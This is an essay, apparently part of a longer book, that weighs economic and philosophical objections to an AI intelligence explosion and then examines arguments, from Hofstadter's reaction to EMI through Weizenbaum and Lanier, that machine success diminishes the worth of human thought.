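Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each further catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

His main evidence comes from economists. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working on it. Between 1971 and 2014 the density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of about forty companies by the wage of a skilled worker. Depending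 on which spending they counted across the industry, the increase was between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Beyond chips, Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in crops, medicine and more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined. Across the American economy, it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a sceptical history of AI forecasts, puts the aggregate decline at about half every 13 years.

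Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that the comparison is unfair to the later researchers. By their time chips were some 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so one more doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first had. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But forecasts of exponential or hyperbolic growth depend on proportional gains, so the objection does little to support them.

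A better reply uses their own figures. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, roughly a three-million-fold increase. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or only about 14 per cent per doubling. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and each doubling of density had raised their total research output by more than 14 per cent, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Denser chips could plausibly have raised output that much by running more programs for the same money.

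Thorstad is right that new ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking, so machines cannot escape diminishing returns. The pace of progress depends on whether the number of researchers, human or machine, grows faster than ideas become scarce. The calculation assumes, though, that research consists entirely of thinking and that the next twenty doublings would be no harder than the last. For AI research itself, the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues still fall short of the threshold.

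Diminishing returns don't rule out runaway growth in the wider economy either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models companies that automate work by learning from data. If the economy also accumulates capital, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, even if extra data helps less and less. The result depends on the model's assumptions, so it shows only that diminishing returns and runaway growth are mathematically compatible.

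Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that progress slows as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they need more specialised knowledge and more intricate theories. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought that software with human-level intelligence would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition, so they expected the brake to delay it. Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be so complicated, because the part of the genome that specifies it compresses to some tens of millions of bytes.

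Engineers have since trained large networks on text and on tasks with checkable answers, producing systems that write software and prove theorems. They did this without a good theory of human thought, or even of the networks. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that a theory of human thought had to come first. The brake may still apply to brain science, and perhaps to AI if further improvement requires people or machines to understand why the networks work.

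### Bottlenecks

A process with many steps can't go faster than its slowest step allows. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent on reading, programming and analysis and 10 on waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the first part a hundred times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times as fast.

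Thorstad expects several such obstacles. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Some algorithms may also be close to the best possible, though that is hard to know in advance. In 2026, for example, AI systems produced algorithms for problems whose existing solutions many specialists had thought could not be improved.

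Only the fastest scenarios require "overnight" change. A ninefold speed-up would fit a century of research into eleven years, and most people would not call that slowing. The limit also rises when somebody finds a way around the slow step, so the last few steps to be automated can matter more than all the earlier ones. If a good simulation replaced nine of the ten days of waiting and ran a hundred times as fast, the project would take just under two days, and the total speed-up would rise from 9 to 50.

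Economic theory supports the same view. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. The dispute is largely over whether automation would be complete. Jaffe and Sherburn quantify the bottleneck argument for AI laboratories, calculating that the acceleration fades if human researchers or experiments take too much of the budget. I expect bottlenecks to slow progress less in software, where a failed experiment wastes an hour of computing, than in medicine, where it may take a year and harm somebody's health.

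### Physical limits and S-curves

Nothing physical grows forever. Thorstad's example is the decline of Moore's law. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, packing them closer makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any other route to better AI to have its own limits.

Such limits exist, but they may be far away. Nordhaus (2015) points out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the energy needed for one computing operation had fallen about ten-trillionfold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible at that power. It would be a strange coincidence if the limits on machines lay just above the level evolution happened to reach.

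Resources can limit the speed of growth long before physics stops it. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a cap on borrowing means that capital can grow at most exponentially in the long run, and the growth of chip factories and power supplies limits how much computing that capital can buy. A feedback loop in software alone could go faster for a while, because it would get more out of existing chips.

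The physicist Theodore Modis makes a more general objection in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011). He argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve. The curve follows the equation dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the quantity that is growing, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, that term shrinks to zero and growth stops.

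The two curves are almost identical at first. With a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, they compare as follows:

| S-curve | Matching exponential | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 111 | 11% |
| 130 | 149 | 15% |
| 500 | 999 | 100% |
| 900 | 8,991 | 899% |

With a 10 per cent measurement error, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from growth that levels off at a ceiling until it has covered a tenth of the distance to that ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis uses this to estimate when growth will end. He defines the "knee" of an exponential as the point where it starts to look explosive, and calculates that it comes no later than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling. He concludes that only about tenfold growth remains after the knee that Kurzweil identified.

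That conclusion depends on locating the curve's knee, but a pure exponential doesn't have one, and the place where it seems to bend moves with the scale of the vertical axis. Early data can't reveal the ceiling either. When the S-curve above reads 10, a curve with a ceiling of a million would be less than 1 per cent higher, so the same data could precede hundredfold or hundred-thousandfold growth. Kurzweil also expects new technologies to start new S-curves when old ones flatten, as transistors did after vacuum tubes. Modis gives good reason to believe that growth will end, but very little information about at what level.

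Modis has also made testable forecasts by treating history as a series of milestones. He calculated that an exponential trend would bring more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. He later noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve predicted the next one around 2033, possibly as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The exponential forecast has done badly, but the result depends on what counts as a milestone. A reader who counts the AI of 2026 could argue that the 2033 cluster is arriving early.

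### Whether intelligence keeps up with its inputs

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad observes that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, though few people believe they have. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, which found that computing power had grown exponentially in each field while performance improved only linearly. If this pattern is general, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

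I think this is the weakest of the five arguments, because the result depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Neither scale is obviously the right one for "intelligence".

Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is one such measure, with exponential growth since 2019. It only partly meets his challenge, since nobody has shown that a model with a ten-hour horizon is ten times as good at designing AI as a model with a one-hour horizon.

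Thorstad's criticism of the older philosophical arguments holds up better. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by remarking that the difference between Turing and an average human was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Bostrom had assumed that engineers kept Moore's law going with roughly constant effort, which the 18-fold increase contradicts. The case for an explosion therefore has to rest on measurements of AI research, and its defenders now largely argue from those.

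Turing also had other people's mathematics to build on. The philosopher Neil Levy argues from research on cumulative culture that humans owe their success less to individual brainpower than to knowledge that many people have gathered, tested and passed on over generations. A well-known example is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1861, whose leaders starved in a part of Australia where the local people lived well. They had found an edible plant but probably did not know how to prepare it safely. On this view, a very intelligent machine on its own, like a very intelligent explorer, could not work out everything it needed just by thinking.

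However, AI models learn from a large part of what humans have written, and one model's discoveries can pass to a million copies much faster than a teacher can train a student. Individual ability must matter too, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't become scientists. Levy's argument is most convincing for knowledge that nobody has written down, or that people can get only by trying things out in the world. Machines will have to collect that knowledge at the pace of real-world events, even if they can then share it instantly.

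### Slow diffusion and the economic tests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its methods improve quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits, companies reorganise and governments adapt their rules. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production methods to suit electric power. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

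So far the American data fit this. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper largely finished in June, reports that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on overall productivity appears to be small. The data also fit the view that the models were not yet good enough to be worth reorganising for. If so, adoption should be much faster once models are good enough.

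Slow adoption of AI is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion than to an economic explosion. An AI laboratory can use its newest model the day training ends, and its staff are already willing to use it.

Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, proposed tests for the economic version of the singularity. He reasoned that cheap computing need not transform an economy, because people also need goods, such as food, that computers cannot supply. The result depends on how easily information can replace other things. If a 1 per cent fall in its relative price leads people to use over 1 per cent more of it relative to other things, spending shifts towards the fast-improving part of the economy and growth accelerates. If they use less than 1 per cent more, the slow-improving part comes to dominate, and further advances in computing hardly matter. *Failed Singularity Model* describes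 one of his simulations, in which the quality of capital improves by a steady 10 per cent a year and growth still accelerates, because capital gradually replaces labour.

In 2015, American data failed five of Nordhaus's seven tests. Productivity and wages were not accelerating, capital goods were not getting cheaper any faster, capital was not growing rapidly relative to output, and consumers were not shifting their spending towards the industries with the fastest productivity growth. The data passed the other two tests, as capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. Nordhaus calculated that capital's share of income, rising at the same rate, would not reach 80 per cent until about 2100. At that point, economic growth in his model passes 20 per cent a year, which is how he defines a singularity.

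The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators, drops three that are hard to measure or interpret, and adds others such as interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The overall verdict was "no decisive evidence". The two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are less dramatic than they sound because both have been rising for a long time and the lab's method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Output and productivity growth looked ordinary.

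Some economists accept the explosion in abilities and still doubt that the economy will follow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. That would already double incomes in about 15 years. Double-digit growth, they argue, would require all of the following:

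- automation that is fast and reaches the whole economy
- continued high spending on the things that get automated
- buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value
- automated research that makes technology itself grow explosively

The second condition is easy to overlook. If machines made software almost free, people might spend the savings on land, or on care from another person. Growth would then depend on things that AI had not made abundant. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does show growth reaching 15 per cent by 2030, but only in an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work.

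Economists disagree on this. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined the call announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Modest economic growth also would not show that machines had stopped improving, because an economy growing at 5 per cent a year could contain machines that think far better than anyone in it.

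### The claim that machines cannot think

Other critics deny that machines can think, even in principle. They may mean that machines cannot do certain things, or that machines do not understand what they are doing. Only a limit on what machines can do would prevent a singularity.

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, John Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, by which he meant a real grasp of meaning and not just the ability to explain and apply an idea. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese, so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Even if Searle was right, the answers are still good, and if one of them is the design for a better computer, somebody can build it.

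In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on having a body and on a background of common sense that nobody can write down as rules. He was largely right about the programs of his day, whose makers tried to write such rules. Today's networks get around his objection by learning much of that background from examples, an approach few people took seriously in 1972.

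Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith extended the argument to learning machines in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that the mind is a complex system that no mathematical model can capture, so no computer will manage open-ended human conversation. AI models now manage it, at least in writing. Landgrebe and Smith wrongly assume that a machine must model a mind accurately to do what the mind does.

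The physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that mathematicians' insight cannot come from any consistent formal system. The theorem shows that any such system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, but Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a system complicated enough to describe a mathematician. The AI proofs of 2026 leave that dispute open, but they show that machines can settle famous problems without the non-computational insight Penrose believed humans have.

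### What would settle the question

The results of 2025 and 2026 refuted several predictions about when and where progress would stall. Thorstad had cited the slowing of Moore's law as a reason to expect slower progress in AI, but it sped up. *Making AI Inevitable* warned of "model collapse", in which AI systems learn mostly from AI-written material and end up repeating themselves. That has not happened in programming and mathematics, though it remains a possible problem in fields where answers are hard to check. The expectation that AI would be unable to resolve deep conjectures proved wrong within months.

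None of this is evidence against the predictions that bottlenecks will limit research in the physical world, that organisations will adopt AI slowly, or that returns will eventually diminish. Those predictions concern a later stage, so two more years of fast progress in software would not refute them either.

A laboratory could separate AI's own contribution from the effect of the money spent on it by giving similar teams the same computing budget and the same open-ended research problems, with this year's models for some teams and last year's for others. METR's eight-hour trial did this for one small task. The feedback would be strong enough for an explosion if, over several years and on real projects, the gain from each new generation of models outweighed the added difficulty of making the next one. A doubling time that kept shrinking after spending had levelled off would be similar evidence.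 If the doubling time lengthened while spending still rose, the sceptics would have the stronger case.

Knowing how long each part of a research project takes would also help. If the share of the time that AI cannot speed up fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. For loops that need new hardware, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes estimating the threshold for runaway growth from data on chip factories, power supplies and supply chains. Economic statistics will probably change last, because they record what people have already bought and built.

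The figures on chip factories and power are at least partly public. The figures from inside the laboratories matter more for the next few years, but the companies decide how many to publish.

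## Arguments that machine success lowers the worth of human thought

### Hofstadter and EMI

A piece of piano music made the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter lose confidence in the depth of human thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds, music and mathematical logic, he had written that composing programs would not create new kinds of beauty for a long time. He ridiculed the idea that a cheap, mass-produced music box could compose pieces Chopin or Bach might have written. He thought a program that could do that would have to "wander around the world on its own" and fight its way through life. UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?* adds that in the early 1980s he expected any program that composed deep music, or became world chess champion, to need full human intelligence and even consciousness.

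In 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka by EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program that the composer David Cope had been working on since 1981. He had revered Chopin all his life and felt sure that nobody could fool him, so he played the piece several times on his piano. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls that it sounded slightly nostalgic and a little Polish, did not seem plagiarized, and "did not feel emotionally empty".

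EMI's basic method is to chop up a composer's pieces and reassemble the fragments. Two main constraints keep the result coherent. Each voice must flow from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment must appear at a point in the new piece similar to its place in the original. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the shapes must fit and the picture must make sense.

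He began playing EMI's music in his lectures and asking audiences to vote on which piece was genuine. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, almost all the composition and music theory faculty thought EMI's mazurka was by Chopin and Chopin's was by the computer. A student who had made the same mistake described the reaction in the hall as "delighted horror".

Other results were less dramatic. When Hofstadter played short pieces in the style of Bach, about two thirds of the audience usually identified the real one. Hutson (2016) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* that most non-musicians were right about half the time in Cope's own guessing game and most musicians did only slightly better, but that nobody had run a formal study. The Eastman vote is also peculiar, because faculty who couldn't tell the two mazurkas apart should have split about evenly, but nearly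 all of them chose EMI's, as if it sounded more like Chopin than the real one did. A program that recombines a composer's habits might well have that effect, though a single pair of pieces can't show how often.

In his gloomier moods, Hofstadter concluded that Chopin, music and the human mind were each "a lot shallower than I had ever thought". He found the last conclusion the worst, because it would mean that a handful of chips could bypass the brain's 100 billion neurons. He later said, in an interview quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, that reaching human-level AI within a few decades would have made him lose respect for humanity. Ray Kurzweil's apparently optimistic visions struck him as "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind". He was glad that computers were still stupid, and he enjoyed laughing at their mistakes, which reminded him how subtle the mind is.

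In a 2023 podcast interview, Douglas Hofstadter said he had once thought machines would take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now thought they might surpass it within five or twenty. Chatbots had made him wonder whether the mind was less complex than he had imagined. They also made him feel "extremely inferior" because they knew so much more than he did and worked so much faster.

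EMI troubled him because it was much simpler than a person, while the newer systems troubled him because they might become much better than one. These reasons for feeling diminished need separate arguments, because a machine's superiority is not evidence that thinking is shallow.

### The argument from simple mechanisms

Hofstadter's first worry can be set out like this:

1. If a simple mechanism can produce something, then producing it does not require a deep mind.
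2. EMI produces moving music by a simple mechanism.
3. Therefore the human thought behind such music was never deep.

A machine's success with a simple method does not show that human thought is shallow, because people may use a deep ability to do something that a shallow one could also do. In the Noahpinion post *The end of the age of heroes*, the economics blogger Noah Smith describes a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head, often faster than Smith could with a hand calculator. The calculator's method is simple, but we cannot learn from it what went on in the great-uncle's head.

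In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He became one of the best-known critics of his own field. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he argued that a program can match human behaviour without explaining it. He compared the language programs of his day to a machine that rides a bicycle by following rules such as "if you feel a displacement to the left, move your weight to the left". Such rules may keep the machine upright, but they do not explain how people ride.

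The second premise is doubtful too. EMI's rules may be simple, but EMI also contains music by Chopin that a user has carefully selected. Some of the depth Hofstadter heard in the mazurka could have come from Chopin. Cope replied that human composers also rarely invent new sounds and mostly recombine what they have heard. That is a fair point, but Chopin developed his style without earlier examples of it to recombine. Today's AI models fit the premise even less well, since they are enormous networks trained on a large part of what people have written.

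Hofstadter could no longer trust that music which moved him "could only have come from a deep human source". If a program can write music that has the same effect, we can't tell what a composer felt just by listening. But we know about Chopin from more than his music, and losing one piece of evidence for his depth is no reason to think he lacked it.

### The argument from need

The second argument starts from Scott Aaronson's expectation that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem. The first premise is that thinking is worth doing because other people need the results, and the second is that machines will supply those results better and more cheaply. The conclusion is that human thinking will stop being worth doing. Aaronson doesn't draw that conclusion, because he still counts enjoyment and edification as reasons to prove theorems, and the first premise leaves out such reasons.

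Even as a claim about usefulness, the argument has a gap, because machines won't necessarily be used on every problem they can solve. Aaronson puts the cost of the computing behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution at $15 million or more. Mathematics has far more problems than anyone will pay a model to solve at that price, so a person who solves one of the others for free is still useful. This reply will probably weaken as computing gets cheaper.

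Being useful also differs from being indispensable. If a teacher explains a theorem to a pupil who could have asked a chatbot, she has still helped the pupil, and the lesson can still be as good as ever. But the pupil no longer depends on her. For many people that is a serious loss, since being needed is a large part of what they like about their work.

The argument is stronger for learning. A theorem can be useful as soon as it is proved, but a long education becomes useful only years later, when machines may be much better. Aaronson asks what his children could learn now that would be relevant to their future, and he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers. A thirteen-year-old who wants to be useful as a mathematician has to guess what people will need from mathematicians in the 2040s. If she thinks they will need nothing, she may never start, even if she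 would have loved the subject.

The argument from need shows that if machines keep improving, a lot of human thought will lose much of its instrumental value. It does not apply to thought that people value for other reasons.

### The argument from rank

Smith describes a slightly different loss. He argues that most research was always collective, but that a few people could do what the rest of the world could not. His examples include Isaac Newton and Grigori Perelman, who alone solved a famous problem that other mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Smith calls such people heroes and expects AI to make them unnecessary. He thinks mathematicians will still be able to earn a living, learn new things and win respect, but will have to do without heroism, as truck drivers and executive assistants always have.

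Extending this argument to thought in general requires the premise that thinking gets its worth from being better than anyone else's. On that premise, human thinking loses all its worth once machines think better than every human. But the premise would have made nearly all thought worthless long before computers existed, since only one person at a time can be the world's best at anything. It also implies that the birth of a genius makes everyone else's thinking worth less, which is absurd.

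A more modest version of the argument is that machine success lowers only the prestige of human thought. Smith points out that people still race on foot although cars are faster, and expects "mathletes" to go on competing without AI. If people compare themselves only with other people, machines need not change how people rank.

One of Smith's readers thought this missed how most people get their status. The reader's father had an ordinary job at a failing company but was the local authority on birds. When he was old and ill, strangers at a nature reserve reverently asked him whether he was the man they had heard of. An app can now identify a bird from its song. The father's rank among local birdwatchers might be the same today, but fewer people would have a reason to find out. The reader's other examples included diagnosing an engine by its sound and knowing the local roads. This kind of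 status depends on other people needing the skill, or at least noticing it, so a machine can take it away without competing with anyone. This is a better argument than Smith's because it covers people who were never among the best in the world.

Comparisons between whole species are harder to dismiss. Humans have long taken pride in being the most intelligent creatures they know of, and if machines surpass everyone, that pride will have no basis. In a conversation Pörksen published in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum accepted that people feel ashamed when a machine outdoes them, an emotion the philosopher Günther Anders called "Promethean shame". He added that programmers also feel proud, because they made the thing that beats them. But he thought it a mistake to base human dignity on the comparison at all, even when humans win. When Pörksen suggested that AI's failures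 might give people new confidence, Weizenbaum called this nonsense, because it still made the machine the measure of the human being. Hofstadter's pleasure in the stupidity of computers was a consolation of this kind, and it could disappear as computers improve.

### The argument from priority

In July 2026, after AI models had produced counterexamples to several long-standing conjectures, a mathematics student named Kirwin Hampshire wrote a despairing post about what discovery had meant to him. Hampshire, in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, says that creating new mathematics, or even pursuing it, is one way in which people have encountered the divine. He does not mind so much that machines are better. He minds that they will get there first:

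1. A vital part of the worth of doing mathematics comes from discovering something new.
2. Nobody can make a discovery that has already been made.
3. Machines will already have made every discovery that a person might set out to make.
4. Therefore future mathematicians will have to do without that part of its worth.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises. The second premise would be just as true if only humans did mathematics. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he took away everybody else's chance to prove it first. Few people thought he had wronged them, partly because there was plenty of mathematics left to do.

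Hampshire needs the third premise to explain why AI is different. He imagines a library that contains every possible book, with a demonic librarian who reads a writer's mind and completes her story in a million ways before she can. In his version for mathematics, either a machine has already found any proof a person might attempt, or anyone can get it at once with "a mindless prompt". These cases differ, because if a machine could prove a theorem but nobody has asked it to, a person who proves it is still the first. Similarly, the first people to climb many mountains were still first, even though a helicopter could have dropped somebody there earlier. Machines use up discoveries only as fast as people run them, and although they may quickly get through the famous problems, there are infinitely many theorems.

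This reply does not give Hampshire everything he wants. The remaining theorems may be ones nobody cared enough to ask about. A mathematician may also find it hard to feel that she is exploring the unknown if she knows that a prompt would settle her question in a minute. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist whom Smith quotes, says he does mathematics largely because he enjoys the challenge and is good at it. He warns that many people might not want to do mathematics any more if problem-solving disappears.

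The first premise is too strong if it means that a person must be first to have the experience Hampshire describes. Srinivasa Ramanujan, whom Hampshire lists among the mystics of mathematics, worked in isolation as a young man and rediscovered many results that Europeans already knew. His experience of finding them did not depend on being first, though it may have depended on not knowing that others had already found them. Students who work out a proof before reading it in the textbook have some of the same experience, even though they usually know that someone has proved it before.

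Hampshire says that learning old mathematics moves him because he is following a path that another human discovered, so if a machine had made the discovery, he would have nobody to follow. The mathematician Steven Strogatz feels something similar. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, reports that Strogatz's voice broke as he described a letter in which Archimedes told Eratosthenes that there would be "no lack of discoverers" to add further theorems. Strogatz reads the letter as a message to people like himself.

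This argument is about company, and it does not depend on who finds a proof first. Someone who studies a machine's proof has no fellow explorer in its discoverer, or at least no human one. But the machine's proof usually rests on people's work. The Navier–Stokes solution, for example, built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Human readers can also keep explaining such proofs to one another, so their conversation could continue, though it would be less rich without human discoverers.

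### The argument from credit

If a machine does most of the work, the person who receives the result may have little to be proud of. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an "achievement gap". A machine can produce a valuable outcome for which no human deserves much praise, just as it can cause harm for which no human seems to be responsible. They argue that people in an automated workplace contribute less to the final product and put less effort into it, so they achieve less. Since achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, their work becomes less meaningful too.

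Whether this is right depends on what an achievement is. Gwen Bradford wrote a book on the question in 2015, and Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes her answer. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product and that the person carries out competently. Climbing Everest on foot counts, but reaching the summit by helicopter is too easy to count. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. The competence condition excludes someone who struggles towards a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of what he is doing.

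An achievement's product need not be valuable. Bradford says that standing on top of a mountain does nobody any good, but climbing it is still a great achievement. She thinks achievements are good because they exercise two central human capacities. Their difficulty exercises the will, and the competence they require exercises reason. An achievement has further value if its product benefits people.

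Suppose Ana pastes a conjecture into a chatbot and receives a correct proof ten minutes later. There is a process and a product, but no difficulty, so the proof is not her achievement. Her competence is harder to judge. According to Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car*, Bradford holds that people are competent to the extent that they have justified, true beliefs about how their actions bring about the outcome. Ana knows that asking this chatbot for a proof often produces one. This knowledge seems too little to make her competent at proving theorems, but it may make her competent at obtaining proofs.

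Bruno spends three months on another conjecture, rewording his prompts at random and understanding none of the replies, until the model produces a proof. He has worked hard, but he fails the competence condition. Chloe also spends three months. She breaks her problem into smaller ones, notices when the model makes a mistake, and checks that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Her work is difficult and competent, so she has achieved something, namely directing a successful search. But if the decisive idea came from the model, she cannot claim to have thought of it.

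It may be hard to tell whether a real case counts as an achievement. Earlier in 2026 Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On Bradford's account, whether this was an achievement depends on how hard Jin worked and how well Jin understood what the prompts were doing. Jin's profession and use of ChatGPT don't settle the question. Luck would not rule out an achievement either, because Bradford counts the development of penicillin as one even though luck played a part.

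One objection to Bradford is that some achievements seem effortless. Nomy Arpaly's review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with little practice and no exercise of will. If the poems are achievements, an achievement need not be difficult. But Ana would still have little claim to the proof, because it is good thanks to abilities she lacks, whereas the poems are good because of the poet's own sensitivity to words.

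Danaher and Nyholm are therefore right that people can get results without achieving much, but it doesn't follow that there will be less achievement overall. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce the opportunities for achievement on balance. Ana's case supports the weak claim. Supporting the strong claim requires comparing these gaps with the new achievements automation makes possible, including projects like Chloe's that may have been beyond her before, and considering what people will do outside work. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, notes the common response that people can find the same goods elsewhere, often in better activities.

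People can also refuse the machine's help. Bradford argues that a proof that takes someone three months of hard and competent work with pen and paper is an achievement even if a model could have found it in a minute. The effort is the same whether or not the model exists. Danaher and Nyholm would object that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that proving a theorem by hand may come to seem like washing clothes in a tub. Bradford thinks washing clothes by hand would indeed be an achievement, but that most people have more valuable ones to pursue. She also points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. This suggests that they think difficult activities can be worth doing for their own sake.

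### The argument from belief

Weizenbaum worried mainly about what people believe, whereas the arguments so far start from what machines can do. He did not expect intelligent machines for many generations, but he thought the idea of them was already changing how people saw themselves.

In his 1972 article, Weizenbaum compared the computer to the microscope. The microscope revealed germs, which made it harder to believe that disease was divine punishment and so changed how people saw their relationship with God. He thought the computer might change how people saw themselves as deeply, but with much less justification. A colleague had said that "the brain is merely a meat machine", and Herbert Simon had written that a man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple. Weizenbaum asked, "How does one insult a machine?", and believed that anyone who accepted such views would lose the ability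 to see a person as an autonomous individual with their own values.

Weizenbaum accepted comparisons between people and machines for scientific purposes, but he objected to calling people "nothing more than" machines. In his conversation with Pörksen, he said that such descriptions destroy reverence for people and make it easier to imagine the world without them. Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, compared them to the Nazi description of Jews as vermin, which helped make mass murder possible. Pörksen found the analogy hard to follow. The history shows that a degrading picture of people can have terrible results, but not that "meat machine" is such a picture or that most people will adopt it.

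In the 1990s, technology companies were promising "agents", programs that would learn what their users wanted and act for them. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *Agents of Alienation* that agents "make people redefine themselves into lesser beings". In his account, users defer to a program because it is supposed to be smart, and begin to think of it as a person. Soon they think of themselves as being like the program and limit themselves to the categories it can represent. If the program is building a model of them, they start to behave in ways that fit the model.

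Lanier argued that if a judge in a Turing test can no longer tell a person from a machine, the machine may have become smarter or people may have become stupider, and the test can't show which. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he claimed that people were already lowering themselves in this way by borrowing money they didn't need so that simple programs would give them better credit ratings.

The argument has three premises: people who believe in machine minds come to think of persons as like machines, this view leaves out much of what matters about a person, and people treat one another according to the view they hold. The conclusion is that belief in machine minds makes people think less of one another and of themselves, whatever the machines can actually do.

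People do borrow to improve their credit ratings, as Lanier says, but this doesn't support the first premise. They can do it without thinking that the program has a mind, because they only need to know that a bank will act on its output. Lanier's example shows that people adapt to powerful institutions, including ones that use bad software, and they could do this even if nobody believed in machine minds.

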